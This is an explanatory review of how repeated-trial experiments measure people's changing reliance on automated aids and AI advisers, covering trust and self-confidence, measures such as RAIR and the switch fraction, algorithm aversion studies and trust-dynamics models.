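# Dynamic reliance: how repeated-trial experiments measure people's responses to changing automated systems

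## Trust, reliance and the structure of a trial

Dynamic reliance is the way a person's use of an automated system changes over many encounters with it. The system might be an alarm, an automatic controller or an AI model that gives advice, and it may get better or worse while the person is using it. Psychologists and human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have run experiments on dynamic reliance since the 1990s. They usually have a person make the same kind of decision many times with the same system, and record what the person does each time.

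Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022), in *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability*, ran an experiment of this kind. Undergraduates looked at a maritime display and sorted ships into six types, such as cargo vessel, with an automated aid that recommended a type for each. At the start, the experimenters told them that the aid had a record of being right 90% of the time. For one group, the aid was right 90% of the time on the first 40 ships, 50% on the next 40 and 90% on the last 80. The experimenters didn't tell participants about either change, so they could find out only by seeing whether the aid's answers turned out right or wrong.

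### Reliability, trust, self-confidence and reliance

Reliability is the share of cases in which a system is correct. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing which trials it covers. The aid was right on 128 of the 160 ships, or 80%, but that doesn't match its reliability in any of the three phases. Reliability also changes when researchers choose which cases people see. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) used a program that could tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones with 86% accuracy, but they picked the 16 reviews so that it was wrong on half of them, which made its reliability 50% for the people in the experiment.

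A reliability shift is a change in an automated system's reliability during use. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024), a later analysis of the ship data, lists new environments, sensor noise and cyberattacks as causes outside the laboratory. Bad weather, for example, can affect the software that helps air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart. A software update can also raise or lower reliability without any indication on the screen.

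Some advice has no reliability in this sense. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, notes that personal and moral questions may have no objectively correct answer. When there is none, a researcher can count how often people follow the advice but can't use correctness to judge whether they should have followed it.

Trust is an attitude, a willingness to depend on the system when the outcome is uncertain and something is at stake. Researchers cannot observe it directly, so they infer it from questionnaires, behaviour or bodily signals, as the review *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021) describes. Ratings are the most common measure. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) had people move a slider to show how much they agreed that they could trust the system. A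 second slider measured self-confidence, a person's belief in their ability to do the task without help. Other experimenters ask about confidence in the answer just given, which can vary from case to case while a person's view of their general ability stays the same.

Reliance is the behaviour of letting the system's output or action determine the outcome. It often accompanies trust, but it doesn't have to. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but follows the advice because it still seems the best option. A client may also trust the adviser in general but reject one piece of advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), scores on a questionnaire about trust and belief in an AI system correlated only moderately (.425) with how often people followed its recommendations, leaving more than four-fifths of the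 variation in behaviour unexplained.

Self-confidence helps explain why. Hutchinson and colleagues found that people accepted the aid's advice more when they thought the aid was more reliable than their own classification. Someone who believes the aid is right 70% of the time has good reason to follow it if they expect to be right 50% of the time on their own, and good reason to ignore it if they expect to be right 90% of the time.

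A person's estimate of the system's reliability is a belief, which Strickland and colleagues treat as an especially important component of trust. Calibration is how closely the belief, the trust or the reliance matches the system's actual reliability. A participant who still estimates the aid's reliability at 90% on the 60th ship, in the middle of the bad phase, is 40 percentage points too high.

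Researchers who study alarms use "reliance" more narrowly. Mayer, Rogers and Fisk (2009), in *Understanding Technology Acceptance*, give the example of a car that warns of vehicles in the blind spot. A driver who starts to change lanes, gets a warning and pulls back has *complied* with the system. A driver who gets no warning and completes the change without looking has *relied* on it. Compliance is thus the response to an alarm, reliance is the response to silence, and Mayer and colleagues call the two together "dependence". Compliance and reliance can move in opposite directions, and a single score would blur that difference into something like moderate use. Mayer and colleagues describe an experiment by Sanchez in which people whose system made only false alarms almost always relied on it and almost never complied, while people whose system only missed events did the reverse.

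Terminology is looser outside alarm research. Holland and colleagues use "dependence" to mean changing one's answer to match the system's recommendation, which most researchers on AI advice call "reliance". This broader sense of reliance covers responses to both alarms and silence.

### What happens in a trial

A trial is one complete decision with the system. (Strickland and colleagues use the word for a block of ten ships, but the more common usage counts each ship as a trial.) In the ship experiment it went like this:

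1. The display highlighted a ship, and the participant classified it alone, using a set of rules.
2. The participant said how likely that answer was to be correct.
3. The aid recommended a classification.
4. The participant accepted or rejected the recommendation.
5. The screen showed the correct answer beside the participant's own and the aid's.
6. The participant estimated, on a scale from 0 to 100, the probability that the aid would be right about the next ship.

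In the basic trial, a person answers a problem, receives advice, and then answers again. This sequence comes from older research on human advisers, where the decision-maker is called the "judge" and the arrangement a judge–advisor system. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people follow AI advice when they should, and found the sequence in 20 of them. Four studies, some of which also used the sequence, showed the advice together with the problem. Showing both at once is closer to how many real products work, but researchers can't see what the person would have answered alone. Schemmer and colleagues therefore insist on a first answer, although committing to one may change how people respond to the advice.

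The remaining steps vary considerably. Step 5 is outcome feedback, which tells participants which answer was correct, and many experimenters leave it out. Schemmer and colleagues gave it on two training reviews and then withheld it for the 16 that counted. Holland and colleagues gave none during the main task, so their participants could see only when the aid disagreed with them, while participants in the ship experiment could see when it was wrong. Holland and colleagues also collected ratings of trust and self-confidence only every ten trials.

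In tasks with an automatic controller, the person hands over an action instead of hearing an opinion. In supervisory-control experiments of the 1990s, people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and chose when to leave a process to the automatic controllers and when to run it by hand. McFadden, Giesbrecht and Gula (1998) studied another controller in *Use of an automatic tracker as a function of its reliability*. In such tasks there is usually no first answer to compare with the system's, and one choice can stay in effect for minutes, so the natural measures are the share of time under automatic control and when the person switches it on or off. This kind of reliance is not interchangeable with reliance on advice. An operator who leaves the controller on may be depending on it heavily or watching it closely, ready to take over.

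### Four measures on one record

Four ratios are the main measures for advice tasks. In the invented record below, a person decides whether each of ten ships is hostile or harmless, with advice from an aid. There are only two possible answers, so any two wrong answers about the same ship must match.

| Trial | First answer | Advice | Final answer | What the person did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | agreed from the start |
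| 2 | wrong | right | right | switched |
| 3 | right | right | right | agreed from the start |
| 4 | wrong | right | right | switched |
| 5 | right | wrong | wrong | switched |
| 6 | right | right | right | agreed from the start |
| 7 | right | wrong | right | kept own answer |
| 8 | wrong | wrong | wrong | agreed from the start |
| 9 | wrong | right | wrong | kept own answer |
| 10 | right | wrong | right | kept own answer |

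The *agreement fraction* is the share of all final answers that match the advice. Seven of the ten match (trials 1 to 6 and trial 8), which gives 0.70. This overstates the aid's influence, since on trials 1, 3, 6 and 8 the person had chosen the same answer as the aid before seeing its advice. If the person had ignored the aid, the fraction would still have been 0.40.

The *switch fraction* leaves those cases out. It is the share of trials with initial disagreement in which the person switches to the system's answer. The person and system initially disagreed on six trials (2, 4, 5, 7, 9 and 10), and the person switched on three, so the switch fraction is 0.50. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) define both measures this way in *Knowing About Knowing*, and Holland and colleagues call the same ratio "dependence".

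Schemmer and colleagues introduced two measures that, unlike these two numbers, depend on who was right. *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) is the share of trials in which the person adopted the advice, counting only trials where their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. The person adopted the advice on two of the three such trials (2, 4 and 9), so RAIR is 2/3, or about 0.67. *Relative self-reliance* (RSR) is the share of trials in which the person kept their first answer, counting only trials where that answer was right and the advice was wrong. Of the three such trials (5, 7 and 10), the person gave way only on trial 5, so RSR is also about 0.67. A perfect score is 1 on both. Someone who always followed the advice would have a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and someone who always ignored it would have the reverse, so the two measures are best reported together.

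In a task with two possible answers, either the person or the aid is right whenever they disagree. Every switch to the aid's answer therefore either corrects an error, which raises RAIR, or introduces one, which lowers RSR. The switch fraction is the average of RAIR and 1 − RSR, weighted by the number of disagreements in which the aid was right and the number in which the person was right. With three of each, it is (0.67 × 3 + 0.33 × 3) ÷ 6 = 0.50. This formula doesn't hold for the ship experiment, which had six possible answers, because the person and the aid could both be wrong. If the person says "cargo", the aid recommends a second type and the correct answer is a third, the trial counts towards the switch fraction but not towards RAIR or RSR.

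Researchers disagree about how to score trial 8. Under an older method, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, it is over-reliance because the person's final answer agreed with wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues leave it out. The aid only confirmed an error the person had already made, and nobody can tell from the record whether the advice affected the final answer. Leaving the trial out seems better if the aim is to measure the influence of advice, but the error still matters to the people affected by the decision, and a count of correct final answers would reflect it.

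By that count the person did well, because their final answers were right on seven trials, while the person and the aid were each right on six alone. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate when the two together outperform either one alone, and this record narrowly meets that definition. Of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, 10 reported RAIR and 8 reported the switch fraction.

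### Four designs

Quite different experiments can produce the same measures. A one-shot study measures reliance in a single decision, though the person may have watched the system perform for some time beforehand. Because each person decides only once, the researcher can calculate a proportion across people but not a switch fraction for each person, and cannot see whether anyone would have chosen differently the next time.

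In other studies each person makes many decisions and the researcher averages them into one score. Schemmer and colleagues did this with their 16 hotel reviews, comparing people who saw only the program's verdict with people who also saw which words had influenced the verdict. RAIR was about 30% in the first group and 39% in the second, and RSR was around 70% in both. An average suits this comparison because the program did not change and participants, who received no feedback, had little opportunity to learn about it.

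The overall switch fraction suits a changing system much less well than a stable one. In the invented record, the aid was right on four of the first five trials and two of the last five. The person took its advice in every disagreement in the first half (trials 2, 4 and 5) and in none in the second. Their overall switch fraction was 0.50, but someone who wavered throughout could have the same score. Six disagreements are too few to prove that this person noticed the aid's decline, but we can see that possibility only if we keep the trials in order.

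A multi-trial study in the full sense keeps the trials in order and analyses how reliance changes across them, whether by block or by trial. Holland and colleagues ran six blocks of 50 trials and calculated dependence once per block. Reliability rose from 50% to 100% in ten-point steps for one group and fell from 100% to 50% in the same steps for the other. The ship experimenters recorded an acceptance or rejection and a new reliability estimate after every ship, so they could see how much a single error by the aid changed a person's estimate.

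Repeated sessions over weeks or months extend the same idea beyond one sitting. Between sessions, people do other things and may become more skilled at the task or forget what they last thought of the aid, and the developer may update it. These studies come closest to ordinary use, though the experimenter controls less of what happens between decisions. Raees and Papangelis list reliance that changes over time among the gaps in their field, where most measures still assess each interaction in isolation.

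## Why one-shot and repeated studies can give opposite answers

Researchers who favour repeated trials argue roughly as follows:

1. People usually meet the same automated system many times.
2. Experience with the system changes how much they rely on it.
3. That change can make an effect larger or smaller, or even reverse it.
4. A result from a single decision therefore need not hold in continued use.

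The conclusion is only that a one-shot result might fail to carry over to repeated trials. How often it fails depends on how well each step of the argument holds up.

### People meet the same system again

People use many automated systems repeatedly. A doctor whose hospital installs an alert for deteriorating patients will see it many times, and many people with diabetes choose an insulin dose several times a day. However, *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them in medicine, and found that only 51 addressed the possibility that users change their behaviour as they get used to the tool.

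Some people, though, use a system only once, as a family might with an automated valuation when it sells a house. It can also be unclear whether a system is still the same one. Wang and Baiocchi limit their analysis to algorithms that stay fixed during a trial, but developers update many AI models while people are using them.

### Experience changes reliance

Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience*, had 143 students predict whether a share price would rise or fall in each of 40 rounds. In every round a student could make the forecast or delegate it to a computer, and each correct forecast earned 50 cents. The students knew from the start that the computer was right 70% of the time, and the experimenters checked with test questions that they understood this. Delegating all 40 forecasts was therefore worth €14 on average, compared with €10 for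 guessing, which would be right about half the time. A student could also match the computer by doing its arithmetic by hand, but that took 160 multiplications, and only five students did it consistently.

In the first round, 28% of the students delegated. The share fell to 19% in the third round and averaged 25.2% over the first five. It then rose quickly, averaging 42% in rounds 6 to 10 and 51.1% in the last five, with little change after round 20. If the experimenters had stopped after one round, they would have concluded that nearly three-quarters of students rejected the computer, but roughly half of the same students delegated to it in the last round.

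After each round, the screen showed how the price had moved, what the student had earned so far and what they would have earned by always delegating. Since the students already knew the computer's success rate, much of what they learned was probably that their own hunches were no better than a coin toss. Filiz and colleagues also interpret the rise as a decline in overconfidence. But they had no comparison group without feedback, so they couldn't separate the effect of feedback from that of playing 40 rounds.

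The slow start also illustrates the difference between *stated accuracy*, the figure a user is told, and *experienced accuracy*, the share of correct answers the user has seen. Both affect reliance. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) cites experiments, including one in a 2019 paper by Yin, Vaughan and Wallach, in which people relied more on systems that researchers described as more accurate. It also cites a 2016 experiment by Yu and colleagues in which people relied more on systems that they had observed to be more accurate.

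A stated accuracy figure is precise, but users have to believe it, and it doesn't show how well they would do alone. Users can learn both how reliable the system is and how well they do alone from experience, but experience is noisy. If a system is right 70% of the time and its errors are independent, about one user in six will see it get at most two of the first five cases right, and about one in six will see it get all five right. After five trials, these users would have good reason to disagree about the system, although it is equally reliable for all of them. A one-shot study in which people read a percentage and then decide measures only their response to that figure. People who keep using the system also have their own experience of it to go by, so they may behave differently even if their general attitude to algorithms hasn't changed.

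Experience doesn't always change reliance. *Trust in interactions with AI systems*, a summary of work with Lara Suraci, Robin Cubitt and Chris Starmer, describes an experiment in which people could let an algorithm choose between lotteries for them. From the start, most were happy to delegate to an algorithm that maximised expected value, the average payoff over many plays. Fewer delegated to one that tried to choose what they would have chosen themselves. Over the rounds, people mostly stuck to their decision to delegate or not. A payoff of zero made them more likely to abandon the algorithm that imitated their preferences, but not the one that maximised expected value.

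Wang and Baiocchi mention a second possible counterexample, a field experiment in which a judge had algorithmic assistance in randomly selected cases when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Imai and colleagues analysed the experiment and found no sign that assistance in earlier cases affected later decisions, but acknowledged that their test may have been too weak to detect such an effect.

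When experience changes people's attitudes or behaviour, a single measurement can hide the direction of the change. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, criticise what they call the snapshot view of trust, in which researchers hand out a questionnaire at the end of an experiment. Suppose two people both rate their trust in a system at 60 out of 100. One has dropped from 80 after a run of errors, and the other has risen from 40. The questionnaire may accurately measure their trust at that moment, but it would poorly predict their trust next week if both trends continued.

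Trends often level off, however. Yang and colleagues describe earlier work in which an average person's trust stabilised over repeated interactions with the same automation, and delegation in the share-price experiment levelled off in a similar way. About 50% of the students delegated in round 25 and 52% in round 40, so a single measurement in round 25 would have predicted the group's rate in the final round well. Individuals can still be moving in opposite directions when the average is flat. The timing of a single measurement can matter as much as the lack of repeated ones.

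### Algorithm aversion and the single binding choice

An influential finding about reliance comes from experiments that combined repeated exposure with a one-shot measure. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) used five studies with 2,367 participants to test the prediction that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human forecaster after seeing both make mistakes.

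In the first study, 361 people played the part of an admissions officer. From details such as test scores and work experience, they had to predict how successful real MBA students had been, as a percentile among their classmates. The experimenters told them that "thoughtful analysts" had built a statistical model for the same job, and then assigned them at random to four groups:

- One group made 15 forecasts and saw the true result after each.
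- Another saw 15 of the model's forecasts, again with the true results.
- A third made 15 forecasts and saw the model's forecasts and the true results alongside their own.
- The control group skipped this stage.

All participants then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for the next ten students. Each forecast within five percentiles of the truth would earn a dollar. The choice was binding for all ten students, and participants got no feedback while they made their forecasts.

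People who had seen the model perform were much less likely to choose it. They also had less confidence in it, averaging 2.49 on a five-point scale if they had seen only its forecasts and 2.63 if they had seen both its forecasts and their own, compared with 3.04 in the control group. Their confidence in their own forecasts hardly varied, whether or not they had seen their own errors. In the group that saw both, the model missed by 23 percentiles on average and the participants by 27. An error of 23 percentiles is large, so some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable, but it was a mistake for participants to choose their own forecasts instead, because those were less accurate on average.

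Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey got similar results when the model outperformed people by a much larger margin. In two of the studies, participants predicted how US states ranked by number of airline passengers, and their average error was nearly twice the model's. Across all five studies, 741 people saw how both the model and a human forecaster performed, and 610 of them saw the model do better. Four studies had comparison groups. In three of these, even people who had seen the model do better chose it significantly less often than people who had never seen it perform. In the fourth, a smaller airline study, the difference could have been due to chance. The pattern also appeared when the alternative to the model was another participant's forecasts, so pride in one's own forecasts doesn't fully explain it.

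Self-confidence also affected people's choices. In one study, the experimenters varied how close a forecast had to be to earn money. People who could earn money with forecasts up to 20 percentiles off were more confident in their own forecasts than people under stricter rules (3.20 versus 2.67). They were also less likely to choose the model, although both groups had about the same confidence in it.

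Participants in these studies watched 10 or 15 forecasts, but Dietvorst and colleagues measured their reliance only once. Participants couldn't use the model while they watched, so nobody earned anything by following it or lost anything by ignoring it. Once they had chosen, they couldn't change their minds. The experiments are strong evidence about how a record of errors affects a binding choice, but they don't show how people would respond to further errors if they could choose again after each one.

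Other researchers often cite the paper as evidence that people distrust algorithms in general. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, point out that people in the control groups, who had not seen the model err, chose it more often than the human forecasts. In their own experiments, people favored advice from algorithms. In one, 202 people estimated a stranger's weight from a photograph, were advised that it was 163 pounds (the true figure was 164) and could then revise their estimate. Some read that the advice came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average estimate of people in an earlier experiment.

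Logg, Minson and Moore measured *weight on advice*, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the advice, as a fraction of the distance between the two. Someone who first estimates 150 pounds, is advised 163 and then answers 156 has moved 6 of the 13 pounds, so their weight on advice is 0.46. The average was 0.45 when people thought the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from other people. Logg and colleagues call this preference for algorithmic advice *algorithm appreciation*.

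These two results point in opposite directions even though both come from one decision per person, so repetition can't explain the difference. People in the photograph experiment hadn't seen the algorithm make any mistakes, and the experiment compared an algorithm with other people. Appreciation weakened when Logg and colleagues had people choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, and it was also weaker among professionals who made forecasts regularly. If a one-shot study and a repeated study have different results, the number of trials is only one possible reason. The studies may also differ in what participants knew about the adviser and in what they could use instead.

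### How repetition can shrink or reverse an effect

A change in reliance over time doesn't by itself make a one-shot comparison misleading. Suppose people initially follow an algorithm 10 percentage points more often than a human adviser. If they come to follow both 20 points more often over the next month, the gap is still 10 points. The gap changes only if experience affects reliance on one adviser more than on the other.

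Wang and Baiocchi provide a way to break such changes down, in terms of how good people's decisions are. The *immediate effect* of assistance at a given time is the difference between people who are receiving it for the first time and people who have never had it. The *habituation effect* is the difference between people who have had it all along and those first-time users. The sum of the two is the *global effect*, the difference between having had assistance all along and never having had it:

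global effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

In an invented example, doctors without an alert make the right decision for 70% of patients. Doctors seeing the alert for the first time get 78% right, but those who have had it for months have started to ignore it and get only 66% right. The immediate effect is +8 points, the habituation effect is −12 and the global effect is −4. A one-shot study would correctly find a benefit, but a hospital that installed the alert because of that result would end up with worse decisions. The reverse can happen if a tool confuses people at first but helps them once they learn to use it.

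In *Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion*, Lin examined 221,000 dosing decisions by patients who use an algorithm to help set their insulin doses. Their use of the algorithm fell less after its mistakes than it rose after their own, the opposite of what we would expect if people lost confidence in algorithms faster than in themselves. The patients weren't randomly assigned to experience mistakes, so these data can't show on their own that repetition was responsible. Lin's controlled laboratory experiment gives better evidence on this point. People were less forgiving of algorithms' mistakes than of humans' when decisions were one-shot, as Dietvorst and colleagues had found, and more forgiving when decisions were repeated.

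This asymmetry can have a large cumulative effect. Suppose a patient becomes 2 percentage points less likely to use the algorithm after each of its mistakes, and 5 points more likely after each of their own. If both err equally often, use of the algorithm will gradually increase, and it will increase faster if the algorithm makes fewer mistakes than the patient. Lin concludes that feedback about performance is not the fundamental cause of algorithm aversion, and that such feedback may increase adoption in repeated use.

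The number of decisions a choice covers may matter because choosing the wrong adviser affects all of them. Someone who has to commit to a single forecaster for ten rounds must decide on the record so far, and Dietvorst and colleagues found that most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human. People who choose again each round can give the algorithm another try while risking only one bad decision, and can return to it when their own judgement proves wrong. Researchers could test this explanation by varying how many decisions each choice covers and keeping everything else the same.

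*Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* (Leffrang, Bösch and Müller, 2023) looked at what happens after an adviser makes one serious mistake. The 87 participants in the analysis managed flood defences for ten rounds. In each round they forecast a river's water level, saw an adviser's forecast, could revise their own and then learned the true level. They lost tokens, which were worth money, for every centimetre of error. The experimenters told 42 of them that the adviser was an algorithm and 45 that it was a human expert, but gave both groups the same forecasts. The first round's advice was so bad that anyone who followed it lost 30% of their tokens, but the advice in the other nine rounds was good.

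Between the first round and the second, weight on advice changed by about the same amount in both groups, so there was no sign of algorithm aversion straight after the error. Between the second round and the tenth, the weight rose by about 0.28 more for the algorithm than for the expert, a big difference given that the average weight was 0.36.

The evidence is thin, though. The analysis of the later rise covered 76 people, and the result was significant only at the 10% level until Leffrang and colleagues adjusted for participants' initial expectations. Participants could also see the adviser's average error over the previous 34 periods, which may have made the first mistake look like an outlier. No participant had an adviser that performed well from the start, so it isn't clear how much of the rise was a recovery from the error.

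Repetition can weaken a preference for human advice over an algorithm's without reversing it. In *A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use* (Chacon, Kausel and Reyes, 2022), 401 people made financial predictions over 18 days, outside the laboratory, with advice from an algorithm or a human. When the advice was inaccurate, people tended to use the algorithm's advice less than the human's across the whole period, though the gap was large at first and then shrank. A one-shot study on the first day would have got the direction right but exaggerated the gap.

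The quality of the later advice may partly explain why these results differ. In the flood experiment, the adviser made one bad forecast and then did well, which gave people a reason to rely on it again. In seven studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that consumers tend to avoid algorithmic advice because they assume, often wrongly, that algorithms can't learn from their mistakes the way people can. A person who makes only one decision can't test that assumption, but over many decisions a run of good advice would count against it and a run of bad advice would seem to confirm it.

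What people learn from experience also depends on how they compare outcomes. *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* reports five studies with 1,351 participants. In the first, the researchers collected advice from people who already had experience with a set of lotteries. These people favoured the option that did better most of the time, even when it was worse on average. Suppose, for example, that option A always pays £10, while option B pays £11 nine times out of ten and loses £10 the other time. B does better on 90% of plays, but its average payoff is only £8.90.

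In the other four studies, participants chose repeatedly between lotteries without knowing the odds, with advice from both a human and an algorithm. Some algorithms recommended the option with the higher average payoff, and others the one that did better most often. Participants learned to prefer whichever adviser, human or algorithm, more often recommended the option that usually did better, and this often reversed their initial preference. The pattern depended on how easy it was to tell which adviser was better most of the time. An initial preference for humans or algorithms, which a one-shot study would measure, may therefore be a poor guide to whose advice people follow later. Experience also doesn't necessarily lead people to the adviser whose recommendations pay more on average. Someone who learned to follow advice to choose option B would be £1.10 worse off per play, on average, than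 someone who stayed with A.

People can also care more about near-perfect answers than about averages. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes studies in which participants chose between two forecasting models with the same average performance. They preferred the model more likely to be exactly or almost exactly right, even though it also missed badly more often. Participants may therefore consider one adviser clearly better even when researchers have given both the same average accuracy.

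### When a one-shot study is the better choice

The students in the share-price experiment had to keep choosing for 40 rounds, whether they liked the computer or not. An investor who rejected a similar tool on the first day could close the app and would never gain the experience that changed many of the students' minds. For a company that wants to know how many people will try its product, the 28% in round 1 is more useful than the 51% at the end.

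Some decisions are also too rare for experience to build up. A patient may use an AI model to help choose a treatment for a serious illness only once in their life. A study in which people make 40 such choices in a row, and see the outcome after each, would measure behavior in a situation that patient will never face.

One-shot studies also allow cleaner causal comparisons. Logg and colleagues gave everyone the same advice and varied only its supposed source, so they could attribute the difference in weight to the source. In a repeated experiment, random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but participants' own choices then affect their later experience. In the flood experiment, participants who followed the first forecast lost a large part of their money, while those who ignored it could have lost much less. People with the same adviser therefore entered the second round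 with quite different experiences. Practice and fatigue also build up over the trials. The adviser's label can still cause a gap that appears by the tenth round, but it is harder to say how.

Some repeated designs handle this better than others. Many researchers randomise assistance decision by decision, so the same doctor may get an alert for one patient but not for the next. But the doctor's unassisted decisions may already reflect earlier alerts, and the assisted ones come from someone who has had fewer alerts than they would in normal use. Wang and Baiocchi show that this design gives a biased estimate of the global effect if the quality of decisions steadily rises or falls with exposure.

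A simpler design gives some doctors the alert throughout and others no alert. This is the most efficient of the designs compared if researchers want only the global effect, and it may be the best option when few doctors are available. But it can't separate the immediate effect from habituation, because nobody sees the alert for the first time late in the trial.

To make that separation, Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design, in which some doctors always have the alert, some never do, some receive it partway through and others lose it partway through. Researchers can then compare a doctor who first sees the alert for the 50th patient with one who has already seen it for the previous 49. Both have had the same amount of practice making decisions, so they differ only in their experience of the alert. However, the trial needs more doctors, because each starting and stopping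 point requires its own group.

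## How past faults carry over into later reliance

Suppose an automatic pump delivers the wrong flow on Monday and works perfectly on Tuesday, but its operator still runs it by hand all Tuesday. The operator may still distrust the pump, or may trust it again but stay in manual mode out of habit. Either way, Monday's fault has carried over into Tuesday's reliance. More evidence that the pump works would help a distrustful operator but might not change the behavior of one who already trusts it.

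### Trust after a fault

John Lee and Neville Moray published an early experiment on carry-over in 1992. Participants ran a simulated plant that pasteurised orange juice, and could set each of two pumps and a heater to automatic or manual control. According to Yang and colleagues, each person completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after every trial. A pump failed to respond accurately on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slightly while the pump was reliable and dropped sharply after the faults.

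Faults in such a plant can be transient, meaning that they soon disappear, or continuous. In his doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) found that both kinds affected trust over several trials. If trust depended only on current performance, a transient fault would have lowered only one rating.

Lee and Moray began with a regression that predicted trust from the plant's output and any fault on the same trial. To capture the delay, they then added terms for the previous trial and called the result a "trust transfer function". Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, write it like this:

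T(t) = φ₁T(t−1) + A₁P(t) + A₁φ₂P(t−1) + A₂F(t) + A₂φ₃F(t−1) + a(t)

T(t) is trust on trial t, P is performance (the plant's output divided by its input), F is the occurrence of a fault, and a(t) is random variation. A₁ and A₂ are the weights of performance and faults, and the φ terms determine how much of the previous trial carries over. Trust on each trial is therefore part of the trust from the previous trial, plus the effects of performance and faults from both trials.

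Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, take 0.5 as the value that fitted the inertia of trust in this experiment. If we use that value for φ₁ and ignore the other carry-over terms, a fault that lowers trust by 4 points will leave it 2 points lower on the next trial, 1 point lower on the one after and half a point lower on the one after that, even if the pump works perfectly on all three trials.

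The ratings may exaggerate how closely trust follows performance. The experimenters told participants that they would "assess the plant's performance" on predictability, dependability, faith and trust, and *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) suggests that this wording may have led people to base their ratings on performance alone. People who rate the same pump every few minutes may also start from their last rating and adjust it, which would look like inertia in trust. As Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues point out, researchers also can't apply the model directly to settings where nobody has defined figures for performance and faults. The later model in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) still computes new trust from recent performance and earlier trust, but it switches between linear equations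 so that good and bad performance can have effects of different sizes.

### Trust, self-confidence and the last choice

An operator who distrusts a pump may still leave it on automatic if they expect to do worse by hand. In their second major paper, published in 1994, Lee and Moray therefore predicted the use of automatic control from the difference between trust and self-confidence. They also included the operator's previous use of automatic control and a personal bias towards one mode or the other:

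automatic control now = part of its use on the last trial + weight × (trust − self-confidence) + personal bias + random variation

If an operator rates their trust at 6 and their self-confidence at 8, the difference makes manual control more likely. A colleague with ratings of 4 and 2 trusts the pump less but is pushed towards automatic control, because their trust exceeds their self-confidence. The first term represents persistence in behaviour. Even if trust and self-confidence are equal, someone who used automatic control on the last trial is more likely to use it on this one.

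In the second of the four experiments in his thesis, Lee found that a time-series model of this kind explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in how much people used the plant's three controllers. Trust and self-confidence may not explain that much by themselves. When people rarely change mode, a model can fit well by predicting that they will do the same as last time, and the bias term accounts for people who always prefer one mode. In a third experiment with different faults, the model again described how people used the controllers. Their estimated biases corresponded to their general attitudes to automation, which suggests that the bias term reflects something real.

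The difference between trust and self-confidence also predicts reliance outside the juice plant. In *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Patton (2023) found that people used automation more when their trust was higher and their self-confidence lower, both in a simulated warehouse and in a search for hostile ships. In the first ship experiment, she collected the trust and self-confidence ratings only at the end, so they could partly reflect how much people had used the automation.

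### Faults that do no damage

In *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, Muir and Moray (1996) ran two experiments with a simulated process control task. They found that any sign of incompetence in the automation significantly reduced trust, even when it had no effect on the system's overall performance. For example, an operator might lose trust in a pump that delivers slightly the wrong flow, even if the plant produces as much as before.

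Distrust spread from one function of an automatic component to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component or to other systems. This seems reasonable, because two functions of one pump may share a sensor or some software, in which case a fault in one is evidence about the other. Operators used the automation they trusted and preferred to do the job by hand when they distrusted it, so a harmless fault could lead them to stop using a controller that still worked.

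FORRT, a group that promotes open and reproducible research, lists a 2021 replication as failed. The mismatch was in which aspect of trust best predicted overall trust. Dependability was the best predictor throughout the replication, whereas the original had pointed to faith. Participants in the replication also used automatic control more than manual control, unlike the original operators. Neither difference directly contradicts the finding about harmless faults, but the failure is a reason not to assume that every result from the original plant would reappear with new participants.

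### Complacency after a steady record

Good performance can carry over too. Muir and Moray found that operators monitored automation less when they trusted it more, and Lee found that operators checked untrusted controllers more often. An operator who has stopped checking a controller will miss some faults that would have lowered their trust.

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested how an automated system's steady record affects how people monitor it. Across two experiments, 40 people used a flight simulator on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. In the main experiment, they kept a moving target centred with a joystick and balanced the fuel in the aircraft's tanks while automation watched four gauges for malfunctions. In an earlier report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and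 colleagues (1992) give the details of this experiment for 24 participants.

Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block. When the automation detected one, a red light came on and the computer fixed the problem. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice that a gauge had drifted and press the right key. The experimenters told participants to concentrate on the joystick and fuel tasks, but warned them that the automation was imperfect and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

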